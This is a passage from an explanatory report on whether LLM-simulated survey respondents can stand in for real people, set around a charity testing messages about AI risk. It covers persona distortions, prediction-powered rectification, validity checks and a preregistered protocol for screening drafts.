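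The scoring makes this comparison less clear because it measures a model's error against that of an even split. If people split 90–10 and a model predicts 80–20, its score is 75. If they split 55–45 and it predicts 65–35, the error is again 10 points, but the score is −100, because a model that knew nothing and divided its answers evenly would have been only 5 points out. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models tend towards even answers, so some of their apparent success on divisive questions may come from this tendency rather than from knowing what people think.

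Hu and colleagues also read the base models' answers from token probabilities but asked the trained models to state percentages, so the change in method may have contributed to the difference.

Using a base model wouldn't solve the charity's problem. Hu and colleagues estimate that further training lowered scores by 1.7 points by narrowing the range of answers, but raised them by 6.5 points in other ways, probably by making models better at following instructions. The further-trained version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 27.6, compared with 13.3 for the base version.

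Preference training can also remove hostile answers. In another experiment by Lyman and colleagues, six pairs of base and preference-trained models completed statements by people who liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group, such as Muslims or Republicans. In a third of the prompts, the person disliked the group. About a third of the base models' answers were negative, compared with 9% of the trained models', even though the trained models were instructed not to editorialise.

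The researchers then asked the same personas about cargo shorts, and the difference in negativity disappeared. Training seems to have discouraged hostility towards groups of people more than negative opinions in general. Contempt for a message about AI may be closer to contempt for cargo shorts, in which case a model might express it readily. But if a real person would dismiss the message by insulting the scientists behind it, the persona could be more polite than that person.

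### Traits that decide too much

Narrower output can't be the whole explanation, because simulated answers sometimes vary more than human ones. Suchecki and Florès found this on six of their 15 questions with Gemini and on two with GPT-5-mini. On whether children should learn obedience, the facts in the persona prompts alone produced more variation among simulated respondents than real people showed in total.

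Suchecki and Florès argue that the model gives the answer it associates with a profile, but a real person with that profile may answer quite differently. They estimated the typical human answer for each profile and checked how closely individual answers followed it. The correlation was 0.59 for Gemini, 0.55 for GPT-5-mini and 0.44 for the real people. The two models' answers correlated at 0.28 and 0.26, respectively, with those of the particular people they were simulating.

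The models' answers also depended less on where people lived, and more on their personal values, than people's own answers did. Where people lived accounted for 32% of the predictable variation in their own answers, but 14% in Gemini's and 9% in GPT-5-mini's. Personal values, such as wanting to follow rules, accounted for 37% in people's answers, 53% in Gemini's and 70% in GPT-5-mini's. Models seem to underuse facts like nationality, which can affect someone's opinion of a policy without having any obvious connection to the question.

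The predictable variation in the models' answers was spread over seven or eight facts, compared with about six for people, so the models were not relying on just one or two. They differed from people in which facts affected their answers and how strongly.

To check that these facts drove the answers, Suchecki and Florès removed the three most influential ones for each question from 1,000 persona prompts, and the variation due to the persona fell by about half. When they removed only the most influential fact, the next one became dominant on 13 of the 15 questions. The charity therefore can't expect to solve the problem by deleting one dominant trait from its prompts.

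Real answers are less predictable partly because people answer carelessly or change their minds. But such noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to explain the whole gap. The layout of the prompt is a more serious concern, because the list of values always came immediately before the question. The researchers didn't test other orders, so some of the influence of values may come from the list's position.

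Choi and colleagues found similar distortions in three surveys about misinformation, two from the United States and one from South Korea. They gave the models profiles of 1,571 participants, including their attitudes, media habits and the people they discussed things with. The models then rated how accurate false claims were, such as the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and how willing the person would be to share them.

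| | Health | Climate | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between belief and sharing, people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between belief and sharing, simulated | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Variation in belief explained by the profile, people | 7% | 10% | 23% |
| Variation in belief explained by the profile, simulated | 83% | 76% | 74% |

The models answered the two questions in separate requests, so they did not adjust one answer to match the other. They apparently inferred both answers from the same traits. Real people sometimes share claims they don't believe, for example because they find them funny, and keep quiet about claims they do believe.

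The table probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because Choi and colleagues averaged all their models' answers before calculating the simulated figures. Averaging reduces random variation, which makes answers easier to predict and tends to strengthen the correlation between them. A single model's answers might be less extreme.

The simulated respondents' answers also depended little on their social networks. Information about whom real people talked to helped predict what they believed and shared, but in the simulated data, leaving it out made little or no difference to the predictions. Its position in the prompt doesn't seem to be the cause, since moving it from the beginning to the end barely changed the main results.

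The charity would have the same problem with a petition. Someone may sign because three friends have signed, but a model could base its answer on the person's politics instead.

### What the prompt leaves out

Even a better model would miss most of the variation that the 31 facts in the European study left unexplained, because it cannot distinguish between people with identical descriptions.

More information about a person helps a model predict their answers if it is relevant. Zhang and Ma tested how well digital twins predicted people's answers to a personality test. Twins given only earlier answers closely related to personality did nearly as well as twins given everything available, while twins given only demographics did much worse. For the charity, a few questions about someone's experience with AI may help more than hundreds about their shopping habits.

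Missing information explains errors about individuals better than it explains the other errors. A model without information about whether a particular electrician in Ohio is worried about AI could still answer "worried" as often as real electricians do. If every simulated electrician gives the same answer, the answers don't reflect the model's uncertainty.

Models may also fill gaps in a description with assumptions. Zhang and Ma warn that describing someone as 65 years old may lead a model to assume that the person is retired, in poor health or on a lower income. In a message test, the message itself may prompt such assumptions. A model might assume that someone reading a warning about extinction already follows AI news. The simulated groups would then differ in more than the message they read, which random assignment is meant to prevent.

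Suppose the message really raises worry from 55 to 58, but the model assumes that the message's readers started at 57. The simulated average after the message will be 60, so the charity will measure an effect of 5 points instead of 3. Telling the model that a researcher chose the message at random might help, but the charity would have to check this against human results.

### Asking for percentages

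If a model encodes roughly how opinion divides but gives every persona the most likely answer, a researcher could ask it to estimate the percentages directly. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the two approaches using 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study. The study divided Americans into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology, such as white women who are very conservative. For each group and question, GPT-4o-mini either answered 20 times as a member of the group or estimated once what percentage would choose each option.

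The direct estimate was closer to the real distribution in 77% of the 1,680 comparisons. It was also closer on the average answer in 73%, so its advantage wasn't limited to the spread. Simulated members of a group often gave the same answer all 20 times. On average, their answers varied far too little, while the direct estimates varied slightly too much, an error about a tenth as large.

The individual approach sometimes won when a group was nearly unanimous, because giving everyone the same answer is then almost correct.

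This is good evidence that the model contained information about public opinion that its personas didn't reflect, but it doesn't show that the model understood why people disagree. GPT-4o-mini's training cut-off was seven months after the survey's release, so its training data may have included summaries of the results. The test also limited how much the personas could vary, since all 20 simulated members of a group had the same three traits. A simulated audience with different ages, jobs and home states would probably have given more varied answers.

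Ahnert and colleagues tested a compromise that keeps detailed personas. For each person, the model stated a probability for every option instead of choosing one answer, and the researchers averaged these probabilities within each group. This matched group distributions better than any other method they compared. Having the model reason before answering didn't consistently help.

Neither approach corrects what the model gets wrong. Gong and colleagues still found larger errors for conservatives than for moderates. SimBench also asked the trained models for percentages directly, and the best result was still far from a perfect match. The five leading models did worse when asked about a specific group than about the whole population, especially groups defined by how religious they were. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed strongly, so the drop might be smaller on other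 questions.

The charity could ask a model what percentage of a group would choose each level of worry after reading a message, and separately ask the same about people who had read nothing. The difference between the two averages would estimate the message's effect without forcing each simulated reader to react the same way. But Gong and colleagues tested only existing opinions, not reactions to messages.

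## Can a small human sample correct a simulated one?

A few hundred real answers can remove the bias from a simulated result, but the corrected result is usually only slightly more precise than those answers alone. The charity will probably get more from its human sample by using it to test the messages a simulation has picked out.

### Subtracting the average error

Researchers call this correction "rectification." Suppose the charity wants to know how worried the public is about AI, on its scale from 0 to 100.

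1. It simulates 10,000 people who match the population. Their average worry is 64.
2. It asks 200 randomly chosen real people the same question. Their average is 56.
3. It simulates those 200 people as well, from their own descriptions. Their simulated average is 66.
4. The model overstated the 200 people's worry by 10 points, so the charity subtracts 10 from 64 and reports 54.

Prediction-powered inference, the best-known version of this method, adds a weight, λ (lambda), which sets how much the simulation counts:

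estimate = human average − λ × (simulated average of the same people − simulated average of everyone)

This gives 56 − (66 − 64) = 54 when λ is 1, as before, and 56 when λ is 0, because the simulation then has no effect.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains that the estimate stays valid without any assumption that the model is accurate. The bracket contains only simulated answers, so if the model overstates everyone's worry by 30 points, both averages in the bracket rise by 30 and their difference doesn't change. If the model answers 64 for everybody, the difference is zero and the estimate is the human average. The bracket only adjusts for luck in who was sampled. In the charity's case, the model predicts slightly more worry among the 200 people than among the public, so the estimate moves down by 2 points.

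The method does assume that the 200 people and the 10,000 personas represent the same population, and that the model wasn't trained on the 200 people's answers. The human sample also has to be large enough. In simulations for *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the standard formulas became noticeably inaccurate with fewer than 20 people. Rectification also can't correct bias in the human sample. If people who think AI risk is nonsense refuse to take the survey, the corrected result will leave them out too.

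### How many people it saves

The best λ is the one that makes the estimate vary least from sample to sample. With a very large simulation, it is:

λ = ρ × (standard deviation of real answers ÷ standard deviation of simulated answers)

Here ρ is the correlation between people's real answers and their simulated ones. The simulation accounts for a share ρ² of the variation in real answers, and rectification removes that share of the sampling variance. A rectified estimate from n people is therefore as precise as an estimate from the real answers of n ÷ (1 − ρ²) people alone.

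| Correlation (ρ) | What 1,000 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,040 |
| 0.4 | 1,190 |
| 0.6 | 1,560 |
| 0.8 | 2,780 |

The Columbia digital twins' answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with those of the people they modeled, even though each twin was built from 500 of that person's answers. At that correlation, using the simulation would let the charity survey about 40 fewer people per 1,000, saving $400 at $10,000 per thousand. If the charity surveyed only 100 people, combining their answers with the simulation would reduce the margin of error from 4.9 points to 4.8.

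Using the wrong weight can make the estimate less precise. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and the standard deviations are 25 for people and 15 for the simulation. The best λ is 0.33. Simple subtraction uses a λ of 1, and 1,000 people would then give only as much precision as about 890 people without the simulation, so the charity would do better to ignore the simulation.

Published gains are about as small as the formula suggests. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used four fairly small models to simulate answers to one question about diet and two from Pew surveys. Without correction, the average error was between 35% and 86% of the true figure, depending on how they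 built the simulation. With 100 human answers and the best λ, the error fell to between 3% and 5%.

The improvement after rectification came mostly from the human answers. The best λ, the weight given to the simulated answers, averaged 0.15 for the diet question and 0.3 and 0.05 for the others, so the corrected figures were close to the plain average of the 100 people. Adding the simulation increased the effective sample size by at most 14%, and by 1% to 7% on average, depending on the method. Fixing λ at 1 reduced the effective sample size by the equivalent of 32 to 43 of the 100 people.

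Correcting the overall result can also make one group's result worse. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted everyone's answers by the same amount, the error shrank for six of the seven groups they checked but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. For example, if a model overstates men's worry by 10 points and gets women's right, subtracting the average error of 5 points from both leaves each group off by 5 points. The charity could estimate the error separately for each group, but it would need enough people in each.

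For a message test, the correlation in the formula measures how well the model predicts each person's answer. GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 was for effects across experiments, which is what matters for ranking messages. A model might predict very well which messages have the largest effects and still have little idea whether a particular electrician will answer 30 or 80. Because rectification depends on predicting individual answers, a model that is excellent at choosing messages may barely reduce the number of human responses needed to measure their effects.

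How worried someone was before reading a message predicts how worried they will be afterwards better than the simulation does. The charity can therefore ask each person the same question before and after the message, and the same arithmetic applies. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, each person provides about as much information as two people asked only afterwards. The simulation then helps only to the extent that it predicts something about the second answer that the first doesn't.

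*Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) proposes using the probabilities a model gives to every possible answer, rather than one predicted answer per person. This newer method may get more information from a simulation.

### A good record on other questions

Many researchers skip rectification because a simulation has matched human results before. Hullman and colleagues accept this for exploring ideas but not for drawing firm conclusions. Rectification measures the error for the current question, model and prompt, while a past match only shows how large the errors were on earlier questions.

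A model's accuracy on earlier questions can predict its accuracy on new ones only if its training data didn't include the earlier questions or similar ones. Its errors must also be unrelated to whatever the researcher is comparing. A model that understates worry in the control group and overstates it among people who read the message can have an average error of zero and still exaggerate the message's effect. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model classified 90% of cases correctly, yet 95% confidence intervals based on its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

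They have fewer objections to using a simulation to decide what to test on people, but they warn that even then models show effects too readily. In one large replication project, models produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. A charity that simulates its drafts should therefore expect nearly all of them to appear effective, and should use only their ranking.

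### Fine-tuning and better personas

Researchers can also try to improve the simulation instead of correcting its results. The gains from fine-tuning on survey data have carried over to new studies at least once, in Kolluri and colleagues' work on 210 experiments. Krsteski and colleagues had less success when they fine-tuned models on how groups of Americans had answered 3,229 Pew questions. Compared with a prompt containing only demographics, this made almost no difference on the two new Pew questions and doubled the error on diet, from 88% to 181%. Fine-tuning on people's own reports of what they had eaten on an earlier day reduced the diet error to 7.0%, but simply reusing those reports gave an error of 7.6%.

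A charity with few human answers also has to decide how many to use for fine-tuning and how many for rectification. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers about diet between the two, the error was smallest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for rectification.

The same human answers can't be used both to fine-tune a model and to measure its errors. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Beyond the Mean*, which tested how much a pilot of 74 people could improve a simulation of 1,392 others. All of them had rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID in a 2020 South Korean survey. A model fine-tuned on the pilot may memorise its answers. It then appears to make no errors on those 74 people, so the pilot gives no error estimate to subtract from the model's predictions for everybody else, however wrong those are.

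The best fine-tuned model came closest to the real spread in how well people told true claims from false ones. Its correlation with individuals was 0.37, compared with 0.31 for the best prompt. These results depended on a component the researchers added to choose directly among the answer options. Without it, the same model trained on the same pilot rated false claims at 1.57 on a four-point scale, while the human average was 2.04. The version with the component still did poorly among conservatives, but the sample included only 215 of them. The study didn't test whether the gain carried over to new claims.

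Rectification with this pilot had mixed results. It improved the least accurate prompt's estimate, but it moved another prompt's estimate for false claims from 2.02, which was almost exactly right, to 2.11. All four prompts ended up between 2.11 and 2.12 after correction, presumably because the 74 people were slightly unrepresentative and the correction carried their sampling error into every estimate.

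Another approach is to write richer personas from records of what real people do. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from film reviews, shopping histories and answers to other surveys. They simulated five surveys and measured what share of the answers would have to change to match the human distribution. On the General Social Survey, that share was 16.9% with personas from film reviews and 16.3% with personas from shopping histories. A prompt that named a single trait, such as the person's sex, did better, at 15.1%.

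| Source of personas | Result compared with a one-trait prompt |
|---|---|
| Film reviews, shopping or other surveys | Rarely better |
| Other surveys, with people's true demographics | Better on some surveys |
| 80% of the questions in the same survey, with true demographics | Better by 1 to 2 percentage points |

Part of the problem was that the model had to guess each person's demographics and sometimes guessed wrong. Lee and colleagues' personas consistently beat the one-trait prompt only when they were based on answers to at least 40% of the questions in the survey being simulated. So a charity that has already surveyed people about AI could use those responses to simulate their answers to further questions about AI, but a vendor's shopping data probably wouldn't help much.

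### Checks before use

Some checks need little or no human data. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) asked models to rate, on a six-point scale, how harmful various claims were to particular groups. The models answered as men, as women and as an average person.

If men rate a claim 2 and women rate it 4, the average person's rating must fall between 2 and 4. Six of the models were tested for this on four divisive topics with four versions of the prompt, for a total of 96 combinations. The average reliably fell between the ratings for men and women on at least 80% of the claims in only 12 combinations. A stricter test required one fixed mixture of men and women to explain the average on every claim in a topic, and 19 of the 96 combinations passed.

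A model that produces similar scores for men and women can easily fail this test. If its scores for men, women and the average person differ only by chance, the average will fall outside the range between the other two about two times in three. Several of the newer models did understate gender differences, so some failures may be less absurd than they seem.

The other check uses cases where the answer is obvious. Men and women should agree about harmless statements such as "A circle is round", and Neumann and colleagues expected them to disagree about claims on abortion. Seven of nine models showed a gender gap on the harmless statements and the other two showed no reliable gap on abortion, so none passed both parts. Fine-tuning one model on 40 claims fixed this but made the model less logically consistent.

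The charity could run both checks in an afternoon. It could ask the model for the average worry about AI among Democrats, Republicans, independents and all adults, and see whether the figure for all adults lies within the range of the other three. It could also include a paragraph about gardening among its drafts. If the simulated readers become more afraid of AI after reading that paragraph, the simulation isn't ready for use.

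In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) turn such checks into a rule for deciding whether to trust a simulation, correct it or abandon it. They put the checks that take the fewest resources first and suggest default cut-offs.

| Check | Continue | Walk away |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the simulated sample that still counts after weighting it to match the real population | Above 10% | Below 1% |
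| Lowest correlation between different models' rankings of the groups | Above 0.80 | Below 0.50 |
| How much real answers rise for each point that simulated answers rise, within each group | 0.5 to 1.5 | Outside that range |

Results that fall between the two cut-offs in either of the first two pairs call for caution. Agreement between models isn't enough reason to trust them, because they can share the same mistakes. The final check always requires answers from people.

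That last figure is the slope of a line through the real and simulated answers, which equals the best λ. With a correlation of 0.2 and standard deviations of 25 and 15, the slope is 0.33, so the charity would have to abandon the simulation. However, this decision is unreliable when the sample is small. Tigre and Souto give an example in which a company surveys 200 customers and abandons the simulation for older rural women because their estimated slope is 0.48. If 60 of the 200 were in that group, the true slope could easily be 0.7.

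The rule also allows correction only if the researchers have a record of everyone they invited, including people who didn't reply. A charity that bought a ready-made panel of 200 people, with no record of refusals, could not apply the correction. The method uses this record to adjust for who tends to answer, but it fails if people decline *because* of the opinion being measured. When Tigre and Souto simulated this, their 95% intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time.

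But these cut-offs apply to estimates of averages, so a model could fail the slope check and still put the charity's messages in the right order.

### Twenty-two new questions in Baltimore

The closest published test of simulation as a screening tool used survey questions rather than messages. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Johns Hopkins University, November 2026) simulated 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey. GPT-4.1 received each person's demographics and answers to 258 questions, then answered 22 questions from the 2026 survey that were not in the 2025 one. The researchers registered the model's predictions in July 2026, before anyone had taken the new survey, and compared them with answers from 1,161 residents.

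The researchers wanted to know whether the simulation ranked the questions correctly, because a survey designer has to decide which ones to include. A question that everybody answers the same way wastes space.

| Questions ranked by | Simulation and people | Two halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Spread of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
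| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Gap between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The figures are rank correlations, and the last column shows roughly how well any prediction could do. Two simple statistical predictions based on the 2025 answers reached only 0.22 and 0.19 for the average answer, so the model improved on them. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, but leaving them out raised the correlation for averages to 0.80.

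The rankings were good even though the simulated answers were often unrealistic. The simulated distribution differed significantly from the human one on 20 of the 22 questions. In the simulation, 85% of people walked "a few times a week", compared with 16% of real residents. Only 4% of simulated residents knew nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, compared with 56% of real ones. Fine-tuning on an earlier survey improved the ranking by spread (to 0.44) but not the ranking by average.

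The result on ideology is the most worrying for the charity, although conservatives and liberals differed so little on these local questions that even the human ranking was mostly noise. Ranking such varied questions is also easier than ranking twenty warnings about AI. With only 22 questions, the true correlation for averages could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.90.

### Trying prompts until one agrees

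Registering the predictions also stopped the Baltimore researchers from adjusting the prompt until the results looked good. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) measured how much room researchers have to make such adjustments. He simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological scales, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on racial preference. He varied the model, its settings, the amount of demographic information and whether the model answered the questions together or separately, which gave 252 set-ups that a researcher could have defended.

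The correlation between the two scales was 0.26 among the real people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 among the simulated ones, depending on the set-up. The most accurate set-up gave 0.24, but raising its temperature setting from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18. Set-ups that did well on one measure often did badly on another, so none was best overall.

With only 85 people, the human correlation is itself uncertain. When Cummins split the sample into two halves, the correlations in the halves typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the simulated correlations differed from those in a half (0.26). But researchers can choose a prompt after seeing what it produces, whereas they can't choose which people turn up. Cummins also repeated one of the studies by Argyle and colleagues with 66 set-ups. The match between human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so the simulation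 could be judged a failure or a success depending on the set-up.

Suppose someone at the charity favors message 7 and tries 20 set-ups, none of which ranks messages better than chance. If the results are independent, message 7 will come first in at least one set-up 64% of the time. The person could get this result without cheating, just by trying to improve the prompt until the results look right.

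If a charity preregisters its test, it writes down the model, the settings, the exact prompt and the rule for choosing messages before it sees any results, so it can't adjust them to suit the results. Preregistration doesn't guarantee that the set-up is a good one. The charity can still try out prompts beforehand on messages that researchers have already tested on people, as long as it evaluates the final prompt on different messages.

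### A protocol for forty drafts

Because simulated answers are so cheap, the charity can afford to write more drafts than it could ever test on people. With 40 drafts, it might proceed like this:

1. Choose a model and prompt using old experiments, such as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines. Register both, along with the rule that the five drafts with the largest simulated effects go through.
2. Simulate every draft, a control group, the charity's usual message and the paragraph about gardening. Ask each simulated respondent how worried they are, in the same words that real people will see.
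3. Shortlist the top five, then pick five more *at random* from the 35 rejected drafts.
4. Randomly assign real people to those ten drafts, the usual message or a control group, without telling them which drafts the model preferred. Ask about their worry before and after.
5. Choose the message from the human results alone, even if the winner is a draft that the model rejected.
6. Publish the simulated and human results for all ten drafts.

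With 1,090 people in each of the 12 groups, the human test would need about 13,100 people and cost $131,000. If asking the question twice halves the number needed, the test would cost about $65,000. Testing all 40 drafts the same way would cost about $229,000.

The charity includes the five rejected drafts to check whether the model rejected anything better than the shortlist. Without them, it would learn only which shortlisted draft is best. It has to choose the five at random so that each represents seven of the 35 rejected drafts. If one of them beats the whole shortlist, the model probably rejected several others that would have done the same.

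The charity can score the model by comparing each shortlisted draft with each rejected one, which gives 25 pairs, and counting how often the rejected draft did better. Suppose the drafts' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the model's predictions correlate at 0.85 with those effects, rejected drafts should do better in about 16% of the pairs. At a correlation of 0.4, they should do better in about a third, partly because of chance in the human results. If the model is guessing, they should do better in half.

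One campaign can't settle this. With five drafts on each side, the share will often be as low as a third even if the model does no better than chance. Telling a mediocre model from a useless one would take about eight campaigns of this size, and developers would probably have replaced the model by then. Charities that work on AI risk could reach that number sooner by pooling their results, provided they all register the same set-up and report the campaigns in which it failed.
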